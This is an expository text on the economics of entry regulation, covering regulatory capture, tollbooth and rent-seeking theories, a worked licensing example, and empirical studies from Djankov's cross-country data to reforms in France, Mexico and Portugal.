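Under Stigler's theory, an industry could get less than it wanted, but the theory did not specify how much less. In 1976 his Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman supplied a model. In Carrigan and Coglianese's summary, a rational regulator tries to maximise total political support across all groups, so no single group gets everything.

Let the regulator set the price P. Political support, M, falls as the price rises because buyers resent it, but rises with the industry's profit, π, because the industry rewards its friends. The regulator raises the price until the support gained through profit just equals the support lost among buyers:

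M<sub>π</sub> × π′(P) = −M<sub>P</sub>

Here M<sub>π</sub> is the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, π′(P) is the extra profit from a small price rise, and −M<sub>P</sub> is the support lost directly from that rise. At the monopoly price, π′(P) is zero, so a small price cut would cost the industry almost nothing. It would also please every buyer, so the regulator sets the price below the monopoly level.

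The worked example shows why the price also tends to exceed the competitive level. Suppose the firms have already paid their set-up costs and the regulator controls the price directly. Raising the price from zero to one cent costs buyers almost exactly what firms gain, so a regulator who values profit even slightly more than buyers' money will allow it. As the price rises further, firms gain less and less for each additional dollar that buyers lose.

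If the regulator values a dollar of profit as much as $1.50 of consumer surplus, it chooses a price of 2. If it values a dollar of profit as much as $3 of consumer surplus, it chooses 3.20. The price stays below the monopoly price of 4 however heavily the regulator favours the industry. The benevolent planner's three licences also produce a price of 2, so an observer couldn't tell from that price alone whether it was the result of a benevolent planner or a regulator that favours the industry.

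Peltzman's model also covers regulation that helps consumers. The regulator can win support by raising the price in a competitive industry, but in a monopoly it can win more support by lowering the price than by raising it.

### Officials who collect the tolls

In Stigler's theory, politicians mostly respond to what industries ask for, whereas on the tollbooth view they take the initiative. Fred McChesney's *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation* (1987) stressed that private groups organise to avoid losses from the government as well as to obtain gains. Sidak's *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* explains that, under this theory, officials take part of people's wealth in return for not taking the rest. According to an Independent Institute review of his later book, McChesney meant this to supplement the older theory, in which politicians create rents for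 producers.

In the worked example, officials could threaten the three licensees with a fourth licence, which would cut each firm's profit from $3 million to $1.56 million. Each firm would pay up to $1.44 million to prevent this, so the officials could collect as much as $4.3 million without changing any rule. They could also extract payments from the seven firms under free entry, even though those firms earn no rents, because a firm that has already spent $1 million on setting up would rather hand over part of its takings than close. If entrepreneurs expected this, fewer would enter.

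An official who can sell licences for private gain would sell just one, as would a government that cares only about revenue. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1993 that the harm is greater when several offices can each block the same business. Suppose sellers in the worked market compete the price down to cost, but must bribe an official for every unit they sell. One office would charge 4 a unit and collect 16. Two offices acting separately would each charge 2.67, because each ignores the income the other loses when a higher bribe reduces sales. The total bribe rises to 5.33 a unit, which raises the price, and the offices collect only 14.2 between them, so buyers and officials both lose.

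Officials and firms also benefit from a respectable reason for the rule. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups didn't need to meet. The Baptists argued for the laws in public, which the bootleggers could not have done, and the bootleggers had money to spend on politicians.

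Established firms can play the bootleggers' role. Rasmusen and Zupan cite the American clean-air standards of 1977, which helped high-sulphur coal mines in the Midwest and East by hampering new low-sulphur mines in the West. Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2021), mention Hewlett-Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. Such an alliance gives the firms a say in how the rule works, though it doesn't make the moral argument false. The firms will favour a version that burdens their competitors.

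### The cost of fighting over rents

A rent is a transfer from buyers to firms, and economists long assumed that it cost society nothing. They counted as a loss only the sales that a monopoly's high price prevented. According to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, Arnold Harberger used this measure in the 1950s to estimate that monopoly cost about 0.1% of American national product.

In 1967 Gordon Tullock pointed out that people use real resources to obtain such transfers. Richard Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, takes up Tullock's comparison with theft. A stolen radio still works, but thieves use up time and tools to steal it, and householders buy locks to prevent it. Similarly, a firm that wants a protected market hires lawyers and lobbyists who could have done useful work instead.

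Posner assumed that anyone may compete for a monopoly, and that contenders keep spending until another dollar would bring only a dollar of expected profit. If ten firms have an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth $1 million, each spends $100,000, and together they spend as much as the monopoly is worth. The winner still looks very profitable, because most of the waste is in the other firms' failed lobbying campaigns and rejected applications. Posner thought this was why the waste had largely escaped notice.

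Posner put the average social cost of regulation at about 20% of the affected industries' revenue, using published estimates of how far regulation had raised prices, from 11% for milk to 67% for doctors' services. He then guessed that half the output of the regulated sectors came from markets with similar controls, which implied that regulation cost about 1.7% of national product, compared with 0.6% for monopoly in manufacturing and mining. He called his industry estimates crude. They also assume that firms dissipate all the rent, so they show how large the waste might be but not that it occurs.

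Dissipation is often incomplete. When the Civil Aeronautics Board held fares above cost, airlines competed through better service until the profit had gone, but passengers got some value from the service. Some trade unions admitted only people with a status that money could not buy, such as members' sons, so outsiders had less reason to spend anything trying to get in. Posner argued that even bribery, though a bribe is itself a transfer, leads people to spend resources on becoming the official who receives the bribes.

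Total spending also depends on the number of contenders. In a model Tullock published in 1980, a contender's chance of winning equals its share of all the money spent. Two equal rivals then spend half the value of the prize between them, and ten spend nine-tenths. Visible lobbying budgets are usually far smaller, which puzzled Tullock. Unseen spending on failed attempts may explain part of the gap, but the share of the prize actually spent is uncertain, and the case for a cap on licences depends heavily on it.

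### The worked market under a captured regulator

If an incumbent in the worked example persuades the regulator to issue only one licence, total surplus is 23, compared with 24.5 under free entry. If the regulator issues three licences and the licensees agree to charge the monopoly price of 4, total surplus falls to 21. Buyers get 8, and the firms get 16 minus 3 in set-up costs. When the licensees collude like this, three licences are worse than one because more money is wasted on duplicate equipment.

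The comparison with free entry assumes that the licences made the agreement possible. Seven firms exposed to new entry would find it harder to hold the price at 4 than three firms protected from it. If firms would have colluded without licences too, total surplus under free entry would be only 8, and licensing three firms would raise it even though they collude.

If firms do not collude, the danger is that they waste resources competing for the licences. Issuing three free licences creates rents of 9 but raises total surplus by only 2.5, so the gain disappears once firms waste about 28% of the rents on winning or keeping licences. If they waste all 9, total surplus is 18. The table shows how much waste would cancel the gain under the other caps.

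| Licences given away | Change in total surplus compared with free entry | Rents | Share of rents whose waste cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 15.0 | No gain to cancel |
| 2 | +1.9 | 12.2 | 16% |
| 3 | +2.5 | 9.0 | 28% |
| 4 | +2.2 | 6.2 | 36% |
| 5 | +1.6 | 3.9 | 41% |
| 6 | +0.8 | 1.8 | 46% |

A regulator who favours the industry and issues two licences instead of three still achieves a total surplus of 26.4, more than under free entry, provided the firms spend little on lobbying. But buyers' surplus falls from 24.5 under free entry to 14.2.

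Once lobbying is taken into account, issuing one licence too few does more harm than issuing one too many. One too few lowers the gain and raises the rents, while one too many lowers the gain only slightly and cuts the rents by almost a third. If firms waste 30% of the available rents, five licences are best, with a total surplus of about 24.9. A regulator who expects heavy lobbying should therefore issue more licences than would be best without capture.

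### Charging for the licence

The full entry fee of 3 removes the incentive to lobby for a licence, because the licence is then worth no more than it costs.

Any fee of 2.17 or more leaves the firms with at most 2.5 in total rents, so society is at least as well off as under free entry even if the firms waste all of that money.

Posner made the same case for auctioning American television licences. The FCC awarded them free, after formal hearings in which each applicant tried to show that it would serve the public interest best. An auction would replace the cost of those hearings with a payment to the state. Posner warned that applicants might spend money rigging the auction instead, and proposed legal penalties heavy enough to make honest bidding cheaper than rigging.

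Stigler's theory implies that industry will resist letting the government collect the profits from restricting entry. He argued that if the oil import quotas had really been meant for national defence, a tariff would have been cheaper, because the Treasury would have kept those profits. Instead, the government gave the quotas to refiners free. Stigler observed that domestic oil producers would have been just as happy with a tariff, since they gained from the higher price either way. The government would have auctioned the quotas if only the producers' interests had counted, so he attributed the decision to give them away to the refiners' influence.

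The same problem arises in the worked example. With a fee of 3, the firms earn the same as they would under free entry, so none has a reason to campaign for the version of the cap that is best for the public. Once the system exists, however, they have a reason to campaign for a lower fee. Cutting it from 3 to 1.6 would still keep out a fourth firm and would give the three licensees a total of 4.2. Groups that want the state to spend the fee revenue on them may also lobby.

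A fee is also much easier to introduce at the start than later. Rasmusen and Zupan give the example of a taxi driver who charges outrageous fares but barely breaks even after paying for the medallion, because the original owner collected the rent by selling it. In the worked example, someone who paid 3 for a licence that the state had issued free would lose 3 if the state then imposed the fee, and would fight it hard.

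Resistance doesn't always succeed, as the German sale of mobile-phone frequencies shows. But a proposal to give licences away or sell them cheaply deserves more suspicion than a proposal to charge their full value, even if both allow the same number of firms.

### How much of this holds up

Peltzman has since narrowed the theory. In the 2021 collection, he writes that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation. Businesses opposed the consumer laws of the early twentieth century, the labour laws of the 1930s and the environmental and safety rules of the 1970s. Once a regulator exists, however, the industry usually plays a prominent part in shaping what the regulator does. On this account, Stigler was often wrong about why regulation begins but closer to right about how it operates.

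Peltzman attributes much of the resistance to firms and other groups preferring the status quo because they have learned to work with the existing rules. He saw this in 1971, when he served on a White House committee that wanted more competition in road and rail freight. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the committee that lorry firms and their unionised drivers had frightened too many members of Congress, and the plan was abandoned. As president a few years later, facing inflation and a costly railway collapse, Ford demanded a deregulation bill within 18 months. Congress later enacted everything the committee had proposed.

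The lorry lobby was the kind of small, organised group that Stigler expected to win. Carrigan and Coglianese count its defeat, along with the deregulation of airlines, telecommunications and natural gas, as a serious difficulty for his theory. Peltzman's model can accommodate some of this, since a regulator will change sides when voters start to care more about prices, but it doesn't predict when that will happen.

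Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, adds in the 2021 collection that Stigler overclaimed with the words "as a rule" and based a general theory on two brief case studies. Elsewhere in the article, Stigler wrote more carefully that an industry cannot always get what it wants. This qualification keeps his claim from being absurd but makes the theory harder to test, because it is then consistent with an industry either winning or losing.

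The political scientist Daniel Carpenter objects to the way Stigler inferred motives. Stigler wrote in 1975 that economists should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. By this reasoning, if a rule benefits established firms, they presumably wanted it. Carpenter's counterexample is that the firms that stood to benefit most from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both.

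Carpenter also showed in a 2004 model that an honest regulator may favour older firms because it knows more about them. A regulator deciding whether to approve a medicine has years of data on an established company and little on a new one. It can reasonably trust the established company sooner, which gives that company an advantage it did not seek.

Industries may also capture a regulator to weaken it, which Carpenter and the historian David Moss call corrosive capture. Karthik Ramanna, another contributor to the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, suggests that the choice between seeking weaker regulation and seeking entry barriers depends on costs. Where large firms have a natural advantage over small ones, incumbents will prefer fewer rules because they don't need the state to keep rivals out. Otherwise, they will want a barrier. If Ramanna is right, the firms most eager for entry restrictions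 will often be in industries with low set-up costs, where restricting entry benefits the public least.

Bad regulation can also arise without capture. Shleifer, who has done much to develop the tollbooth view, blames the European Union's slow purchase of Covid-19 vaccines on an agency that saw its job as getting a low price and gave too little weight to the harm from delay. He still thinks Stigler's exchange between politicians and industry is probably the most important single cause of bad economic policy. The evidence for that ranking is thin. Ramanna cites a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who found many theoretical extensions of Stigler's work but described the evidence on capture as "well short of abundant".

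## Cross-country comparisons of entry regulation

Djankov and colleagues compared 85 countries to see whether the public-interest view or public-choice theories better predicted the correlates of strict entry rules.

### Counting the steps to open a company

Rules vary between industries, so Djankov and colleagues described one standard firm and worked out what it would have needed to do to start up in each country in 1999. The firm is a domestically owned limited company with 5 to 50 employees that rents premises in the country's largest city. It does general industrial or commercial business, doesn't trade abroad and sells nothing that carries a special tax, such as alcohol or tobacco. It is exempt from all industry-specific requirements, including environmental ones.

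A step counted as a procedure only if the law required it and it brought the founder into contact with someone outside the firm, so a shareholders' meeting to adopt the company's rules did not count. In Bulgaria, getting the registration certificate and paying for it at a designated bank counted as two procedures. To measure time, the researchers added up the official number of business days, assuming that the founder knew every step in advance and did as many as possible at once. They checked the figures with government agencies and at least one local law firm in each country.

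The average country required 10.5 procedures, which took 47 business days and cost 47% of a year's income per head, or 66% including the value of the founder's time. Australia and Canada had the lowest requirements, with two procedures and two days each. The Dominican Republic had the most procedures (21) and the highest cost (over 4.6 times annual income per head). Madagascar was the slowest, at 152 days. The richest quarter of countries averaged 6.8 procedures and 24.5 days, compared with 11.8 procedures and 55.4 days in the other countries.

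Some rich countries still required many procedures. Starting a business took 15 procedures and 53 days in France, compared with three procedures and three days in New Zealand. The French procedures included obtaining proof of a clean criminal record and a certificate of marital status, and notifying the post office.

Fewer than one in twenty procedures concerned health, safety or the environment, partly because the standard firm was exempt from industry-specific rules. Of the 10.5 procedures in the average country, about six were for general screening and registration, and four concerned tax or labour law.

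The official figures can also differ from what founders actually face. In Georgia, the official route took 69 business days and cost $375, but a legal advisory firm would complete the process in three days for $610. Djankov and colleagues used the official figures because they wanted to describe the rules themselves.

### Outcomes in countries with heavier rules

Djankov and colleagues then tested whether countries with more procedures had better or worse outcomes. Rich countries have fewer procedures and do better on most measures of welfare, so the researchers ran each comparison twice, the second time holding income per head constant:

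outcome = a + b × log(procedures) + c × log(income per head)

The table gives their estimates of b with and without the income term. The last column shows the difference associated with twice as many procedures, calculated from the estimate with the income term.

| Outcome | b, without income | b, with income | Difference with twice the procedures, at the same income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality certificates per 1,000 people | −0.28 | −0.16 | 0.11 fewer |
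| Water pollution, kg per worker per day | 0.013 | −0.004 | No clear difference |
| Deaths from accidental poisoning (log) | 0.66 | 0.06 | No clear difference |
| Deaths from intestinal infections (log) | 2.30 | 1.05 | About twice as many |
| Unofficial economy, % of GDP | 14.8 | 6.5 | 4.5 points larger |
| Unofficial employment, % of official labour force | 19.4 | 13.9 | 9.6 points larger |
| Perceived competition, scale of 1 to 7 | −0.40 | −0.14 | No clear difference |
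| Corruption score, 1 (worst) to 10 (best) | −3.18 | −1.87 | 1.3 points worse |

None of these results suggests that heavier rules protect the public. The certificates showing that a firm meets an international standard for quality management are rarer in countries that require more procedures. The larger unofficial economy in those countries is also a problem for the public-interest view, because unofficial firms escape nearly all the rules.

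The result for intestinal infections, however, is a reason for caution about the method, because paperwork for new companies is very unlikely to double deaths from these infections. Djankov and colleagues included them because some poor countries may record poisonings as intestinal infections, but other differences between countries, such as the quality of public services, probably explain much of the pattern. Holding income constant doesn't remove those differences, and they could also explain part of the link with corruption.

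The researchers tried to rule out some of these explanations. One was that a well-meaning government might rely on paperwork because its courts and newspapers are too weak to punish bad firms. When the researchers held press freedom or the quality of the courts constant, more procedures were still not associated with better outcomes. They also found no such association in the poorer half of countries, where screening might be most useful.

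Another possibility is that poor countries copy the rules of rich ones in good faith and corrupt officials then abuse them. Djankov and colleagues replied that poor countries have more entry rules than rich ones, which copying would not explain. The link between entry rules and corruption was also stronger in the richer half of countries (b = −1.87) than in the poorer half (b = −0.78).

### Which governments regulate most

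Corruption might still be a side effect of useful screening, so the researchers thought it more revealing to look at which governments imposed the most procedures. If entry rules serve the public, governments that are more accountable to the public should have more of them.

Djankov and colleagues found that, at a given level of income, countries with more limited and representative governments required fewer procedures to start a business, by five of six political measures. The estimate for the sixth, an index of political rights, was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. Each extra point on a 0-to-10 scale of autocracy went with about 5.6% more procedures, so a complete autocracy would have about 72% more than a country scoring 0 with the same income.

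France and Italy are prominent exceptions to this pattern. Both are democracies, but Italy required 16 procedures, as many as Vietnam. Both also have legal systems in the French tradition, and countries in that tradition had about twice as many procedures as countries in the English tradition at the same income level. Income and legal tradition together accounted for 63% of the variation in procedures between countries, compared with 24% to 34% for income and any one political measure. The researchers noted that the legal result fits either theory, since states in the French tradition might be more willing to address market failures.

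They did not include legal tradition and politics in the same comparison. This probably matters little, because the two were only weakly related, except in countries with a socialist legal tradition. The choice of measure matters more. When the researchers used the time taken instead of the number of procedures, all six political results were statistically significant, but when they used the cost, only three were.

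### Who appears to benefit

These findings support the tollbooth view more strongly than the view that existing firms capture entry rules. If the rules mainly served existing firms, profits should be higher where entry is harder. Djankov and colleagues looked at the return on assets of listed companies and the returns on projects financed by the World Bank, and found no evidence that either was higher in countries with heavier entry rules. They concluded that the main beneficiaries appeared to be politicians and officials.

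This doesn't rule out capture. The researchers called their profit figures very crude, and listed companies are a small and unusual group in many countries. Protected firms may also spend their rents on bribes or lobbying, which would keep them from appearing as profit. In many of these countries, politicians run businesses themselves, so the same rule can bring them bribes and protect their own firms from competition.

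### What the comparison cannot test

These comparisons show correlations, not what would happen if a country changed its rules. Heavy regulation may cause corruption, corrupt officials may create heavy regulation, or both may have historical causes.

The data are also limited to general start-up paperwork. They exclude taxi medallions, hospital permits and approvals for medicines because of the standard firm's exemptions. In the United States, the official cost of starting the standard firm was about $150. Evidence about paperwork on this scale is of very little use for judging a cap on mobile-phone operators or a safety licence for a chemical plant.

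The findings don't contradict the excess-entry models either. Those models support a fee in markets with substantial set-up costs, while most entry rules in the data consume real resources and apply to ordinary businesses. When Djankov and colleagues replaced the total cost with only the part paid to the government, the results were generally weaker but went in the same direction. But a registration fee that applies to every business is very different from one that a regulator sets to limit the number of firms in a particular market.

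### Comparing industries within countries

Later researchers tried to account for unmeasured differences between countries by comparing industries within each country. Entry rules should matter most in industries that many firms would otherwise join. A few weeks of paperwork may deter someone opening a small workshop, but will hardly deter a company that can afford to build an oil refinery. If the rules have an effect, the gap in entry rates between these kinds of industries should be smaller in countries where entry is expensive.

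This method controls for any national characteristic that affects all industries equally. But it shows only how the rules affect some industries relative to others, not how much they affect the whole economy. It also requires a measure of how easy each industry would be to enter without the rules, which researchers usually take from American data.

Fisman and Sarria Allende (2010), in *Regulation of Entry and the Distortion of Industrial Organization*, measured how easy each manufacturing industry naturally is to enter by the rate at which American firms entered and left it. They found that expensive entry rules went with fewer and larger firms in industries that are naturally easy to enter, and made little difference in the others. Industrial machinery, for example, is easier to enter than papermaking, and they estimated that moving from Singapore's low entry costs to Peru's high ones would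 narrow the gap in the number of firms between the two industries by about 11%.

Existing firms also seem to gain. The same change in entry costs would raise operating margins in the easier industry by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the harder one. Average margins in the richer half of countries were between about 6% and 8%. Djankov and colleagues had looked for evidence of incumbents' gains without success, but the two results are compatible because the effect appears only in comparisons between industries. Among the richer countries, overall margins were lower where entry was expensive.

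Fisman and Sarria Allende leaned towards Stigler's capture theory because they saw distortion and no obvious benefit. They acknowledged that their conclusion assumes fewer firms and higher margins make society worse off. This assumption can fail, as it did in the worked example when the number of firms fell from seven to three.

However, that defence is weak for the rules in this study. They reduced the number of firms mainly in industries that were easy to enter, where set-up costs are likely to be lower and there is less to gain from keeping firms out. They had little effect in industries with high natural barriers, where the case for limiting entry could be stronger. Much of the burden was also paperwork and the founder's time, which bring the state no revenue.

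The study found that entry costs had no effect on each industry's share of manufacturing. When an industry had room to grow during the 1980s, it grew by about the same amount whether entry was cheap or expensive. The growth came from new firms in countries where entry was cheap and from existing firms where it was expensive.

### Fewer newcomers and slower growth

Klapper, Laeven and Rajan (2004), in *Entry Regulation as a Barrier to Entrepreneurship*, studied new companies directly, using over three million company records from 21 European countries in 1998 and 1999. Only 3.8% of companies in Italy, a country famous for its small firms, were one or two years old, compared with an average of 13.5% in France, Germany and Britain. Registering a company in Italy cost 20% of annual income per head, twice the average for the other large European economies.

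Klapper and colleagues compared retailing, which many American firms enter, with papermaking, which few do, to separate the effect of registration costs from Italy's other characteristics. On average across the countries, the share of firms that are new is five percentage points higher in retailing than in papermaking. They estimated that this gap would be half a percentage point larger with the Czech Republic's registration costs, which are 8% of income per head, than with Italy's. Registration costs therefore affect entry, but they explain only a small part of the difference between industries.

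The companies that did register were larger in countries where registration was expensive. Some founders probably gave up, while others may have had to grow without limited liability until they could afford to register. A simple comparison of Italian and British firms of different ages suggests that larger initial size isn't a sign of strength. Italian firms started out larger, but by age ten British firms were about twice as large.

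Klapper and colleagues found that, in industries that many firms would normally enter, output per worker grew more slowly where registration was expensive. If the paperwork had kept out bad firms, those that passed through it should have done better. Relative to papermaking, retailing's growth in output per worker was 0.7 percentage points a year lower with Italy's registration costs than with the Czech Republic's, when average growth was only 1%. The effect was concentrated in firms over five years old, which suggests that a lack of competition had gradually weakened them. The worked market leaves out this effect because its firms' efficiency never changes. The estimate covers growth in only one year, though, so it is less secure than the finding on new companies.

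Klapper and colleagues also checked whether industries might have caused the rules. They repeated the comparison using only small industries, which probably had too little influence to shape national law, and the effect on entry was about the same. They got a similar result when they used only the part of entry costs that legal tradition could predict, but this check is less convincing because legal tradition affects much else besides entry rules.

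The effect was stronger in richer and less corrupt countries. An earlier version of the research, Klapper, Laeven and Rajan's *Business Environment and Firm Entry* (2004), found no adverse effect on entry in corrupt ones, perhaps because officials there don't enforce the written rules or founders pay to get round them. This also makes it harder to defend the rules as a substitute for good courts, since they restrict entry least where courts are likely to be worst. In the World Bank edition of that draft, the researchers cautioned that some regulation increases entry. Rules that protect intellectual property, for example, did so in industries that do a lot of research.

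Delay can matter as well as cost. *Red Tape and Delayed Entry* (Ciccone and Papaioannou, 2007) covers manufacturing in 45 countries between 1981 and 1990. When world demand or new technology allowed an industry to expand, the number of businesses in it grew more slowly in countries where registration took longer. Registration took 62 business days in Italy and 24 in Finland. The paper estimates that this difference reduced annual growth in the number of businesses by about 0.4 percentage points in a fast-expanding industry relative to a slow one. The median growth rate in the data was 1.05% a year.

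American employment growth is an imperfect guide to worldwide changes in an industry, so Ciccone and Papaioannou also estimated how each industry would have grown in a typical country with America's short delays. With this correction, the effect was over 40% larger. Both versions use the entry rules of 1999 to explain what happened in the 1980s. This requires assuming that the differences between countries changed little in between, which is a serious weakness for countries that reformed their rules in that time.

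### From a research paper to a World Bank ranking

The World Bank financed the data collection for the 2002 paper and in 2003 began publishing similar measures in an annual report, *Doing Business*. The report later combined these measures with others on taxes, credit and other matters to rank countries by how easy they made it to run a business. In a 2009 survey of research on entry regulation, Djankov, who had helped create the report, counted 193 reforms of entry rules in 116 countries between 2003 and 2008. He credited *Doing Business* with speeding them up.

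A count of reforms doesn't show how much they helped. A government could improve its score by letting founders pay the registration fee at the registry instead of a bank, which would save them a trip but leave the screening unchanged. Such a reform may be worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether the screening was useful.

The economist Benito Arruñada made a broader objection in *Pitfalls to avoid when measuring institutions* (2007). He argued that the index measured what registration cost a founder but not its value to everyone else. A bank or supplier can use a reliable company register to check who owns a company and who may sign contracts for it. If a government makes registration cheaper by checking less, each may have to pay a lawyer to find this out. The 2002 results don't answer this objection, because quality certificates and pollution figures don't measure how reliable a company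 register is.

The World Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021 for a different reason. Its staff had reported irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions, and an outside law firm found that senior people had pressured staff to change some countries' results. In the 2018 edition, China ranked 78th when it should have ranked 85th. These problems don't affect the 1999 data that Djankov and colleagues used in 2002, but they show that governments that care about a ranking have a reason to influence the people who compile it.

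The Bank's replacement, Business Ready or B-READY, covered 50 economies in its first edition in 2024 and about twice as many in its second. It assesses ten areas of business life, one of which is starting a company. In each area, it scores the quality of the rules, the public services that help firms follow them, and how well the system works in practice.

This partly addresses Arruñada's objection. A country can now earn points for requiring companies to disclose their real owners, even though this adds paperwork. In the first edition, countries scored higher on average for their rules than for the public services that support those rules.

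## Studies of markets and occupations where entry rules changed

Comparisons between countries can't fully separate the effects of entry rules from those of courts, taxes and politics. Several economists have instead studied a single country where a rule changed in some places before others, or covered only some trades. The places or trades affected by the rule share national conditions with the rest, so a gap that opens between the two groups is more likely to come from the rule. Most of these studies measure prices or the number of firms or jobs, and very few estimate how many firms would have been best.

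### Shopkeepers who voted on their rivals

Until 1974, anyone opening a large shop in France needed only a building permit. The Loi Royer, which parliament passed in December 1973 to protect small shopkeepers from supermarkets, also required approval from a board in the shop's département, one of 95 districts in mainland France. This rule applied to shops of more than 1,500 square metres, or 1,000 in towns of fewer than 40,000 people. Nine of the board's 20 members represented shopkeepers and craftsmen, nine were local politicians, and two represented consumers. If the shopkeepers and craftsmen voted together, they needed only two politicians to block a new shop.

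Bertrand and Kramarz obtained the records of about 16,000 applications from 1975 to 1998 for *Does Entry Regulation Hinder Job Creation?* (2002). In an average year, a board approved 42% of the floor space that applicants asked for. Average approval rates ranged from about 10% in the strictest département to about 70% in the most lenient. Rates were higher in large, prosperous départements and lower in rural ones with older populations.

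Because such places differ in many other ways, Bertrand and Kramarz compared each département with itself over time, after removing nationwide changes. They allowed four years between a shop's approval and its opening. For a given stock of applications, 10% more approved floor space was associated with about 0.8% more retail jobs. Hotels and restaurants, which employ similar low-paid workers but didn't need the boards' approval, showed no such pattern. When they also allowed for each département's long-run retail employment trend, the retail estimate fell to about 0.5%.

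A board might also approve more shops because it expects trade to grow anyway. Bertrand and Kramarz therefore used only the differences in approvals that past election results could predict. French shopkeepers tended to vote for the main centre-right parties, and boards approved more floor space where the Socialists had done well in national elections. They found that 10% more approved space went with about 1.3% more retail jobs. This assumes that election results affected retail jobs only through the boards, which is plausible because the départements had little control over taxes and almost none over labour law.

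The total number of jobs lost to the law depends on how many shops would have opened without it, which is hard to judge from the applications. Some developers probably never applied because they expected a refusal. Others may have applied to fill a gap in the market that a rival had already been refused permission to fill, so that several applications stood for one shop. This is the study's main weakness, so Bertrand and Kramarz give a range of estimates. Their most cautious calculation adds one food shop in every town where the board had refused all applications, or where developers were still applying after the last approval. That makes about 700 extra shops and 3% more jobs in food retailing. Raising the approval rate from 30% to 50%, roughly the difference between a strict département and a lenient one, would add about 7% to retail jobs. Approving every application would add 15%. Bertrand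 and Kramarz estimated the gain at more than 10% in an earlier version of the paper.

More jobs don't necessarily mean more surplus. The second launderette would still have been a waste if it had hired an attendant. Bertrand and Kramarz also found no clear change in total employment, so some of the shop workers may have come from other trades.

Prices are more informative. For about 100 standard food products between 1994 and 1998, a 10% increase in approved floor space was associated with prices about 0.2% lower. Boards approved a little under 30% of applications for food shops, so approving all of them would, by the same estimate, have cut food prices by about 2%. Whether that would have justified the extra shops depends on what they would have cost to build and how much of their trade they would have taken from existing shops. Bertrand and Kramarz didn't estimate either, so it remains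 unclear how far the permitted number of large shops was from the best number.

The evidence on who gained from the boards is clearer. Where the boards approved less, the biggest supermarket chains had a larger share of the approved food shops. Applicants in food retailing were also about 5% less likely to succeed if the board had already approved a shop of a different brand in the same town. Local supermarkets had representatives on the boards too, so a law meant to protect corner shops from the chains also protected established chains from one another.

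Officials and towns also benefited. In the 1980s, boards often "encouraged" developers to help pay for a road or a municipal swimming pool to win approval, and parliament banned the practice in 1993. Stigler's theory and the tollbooth view therefore each describe part of what happened. The evidence on small shops is mixed. In the estimate based on election results, more approvals clearly reduced the share of retail workers in small firms, which suggests that the law did protect those firms. In the simpler estimate, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

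### Two-day licences in Mexico

In March 2002, the Mexican government began helping municipalities open one-stop offices for registering small businesses. Getting a municipal licence had taken about 30 days, and the new offices issued one in two days or less. The programme covered up to 685 industries that officials considered low-risk, such as clothes making, furniture making and video rental. Bars, hospitals and makers of rubber products still had to use the old procedure.

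Kaplan, Piedra and Seira (2011), in *Entry regulation and business start-ups*, used monthly social security records from 1998 to March 2006 to study 86 municipalities that had joined the programme at different times. They compared new firms in eligible industries with new firms in other industries in the same municipality. After an office opened, the number of new firms per month rose by about 5% in the eligible industries. Other comparison groups gave estimates between 4% and 8%.

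The programme did not apply to large firms or to hiring by existing firms. Neither changed noticeably, which strengthens the case that the programme caused the increase. But the increase faded after about 15 months. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the offices may have drawn a backlog of people already close to registering, or that publicity was greatest at the start.

The Mexican agency in charge credited the programme with 75,168 new firms by July 2006. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that about 4,000 of them registered because of the programme and that the rest would have registered anyway. They still thought it worthwhile, based on a very rough calculation that put its benefit at 35.4 million pesos and its cost at 5.9 million. The calculation counts only one month of output for each new firm, which understates the benefit if the firm lasts longer. But it also overstates the benefit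 by treating all of that output as a gain, although some of it replaced the sales of other shops and the people producing it could have worked elsewhere. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that a proper calculation would have to account for business stealing, but they lacked the data to do so.

In *License to Sell* (2011), Miriam Bruhn studied the same reform using a household survey that included businesses with no employees, which the social security records miss. She compared municipalities that joined early with those that joined later, and found that the number of registered businesses in eligible industries rose by 5%. Most of the new owners had previously been employees. People already running unregistered businesses were no more likely to register than before, which is evidence against the idea that the reform mainly led existing informal firms to register.

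Bruhn also found that prices fell by about 0.6% and the incomes of existing business owners fell by about 3%. These results don't show how much of the owners' loss was a gain to someone else. If owners normally kept a fifth of their takings as income, lower prices alone would account for almost all of the loss, and customers would have gained what the owners lost. If owners kept half, most of the loss would have come from losing customers to the new shops. Even then, the money wasted on extra shops would probably be small, because a shop with two or three workers is usually cheap to set up.

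Kaplan and colleagues found a 5% increase in the number of new firms each month, or two to five extra firms a month in each municipality. Bruhn's 5% increase was in the total number of firms, which Kaplan and colleagues calculated to be at least 16 times as many extra firms. They considered her estimate implausibly large because, at that rate, the reform would have created more firms by July 2006 than had registered through the programme in her municipalities for any reason. Their smaller estimate also casts doubt on the price result. The municipalities in their study had several hundred thousand inhabitants on average, and a few small shops a month would hardly reduce prices across a city of that size.

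### One-hour companies in Portugal

Before July 2005, founding a company in Portugal took 11 procedures, 20 forms, 54 to 78 days and almost €2,000. The government then began opening offices where a founder could complete everything in about an hour for €360. By the end of 2009, 144 of the country's 308 counties had one. In 2007 the association of notaries, whose members had earned fees from the old procedure, threatened to challenge the programme in court, but the threat did not slow the programme.

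In *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?*, Branstetter, Lima and colleagues (2014) used records of nearly all private firms with employees from 2000 to 2008. They compared the months just before and just after an office opened in a county. The number of new firms rose by about 17%, and the number of jobs in them by about 22%. Start-ups had not been rising unusually fast in the months before the offices opened. Unlike in Mexico, the effect showed no sign of fading, but the data end only three years after the first offices opened.

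The extra firms were small, mostly with two to five workers, and were in farming, building and retailing. There was no clear increase in high-technology industries. The founders of the extra firms were older and less educated than other founders, and more likely to be women. Most founders had previously worked for someone else, so the reform did more than move existing businesses out of the informal economy.

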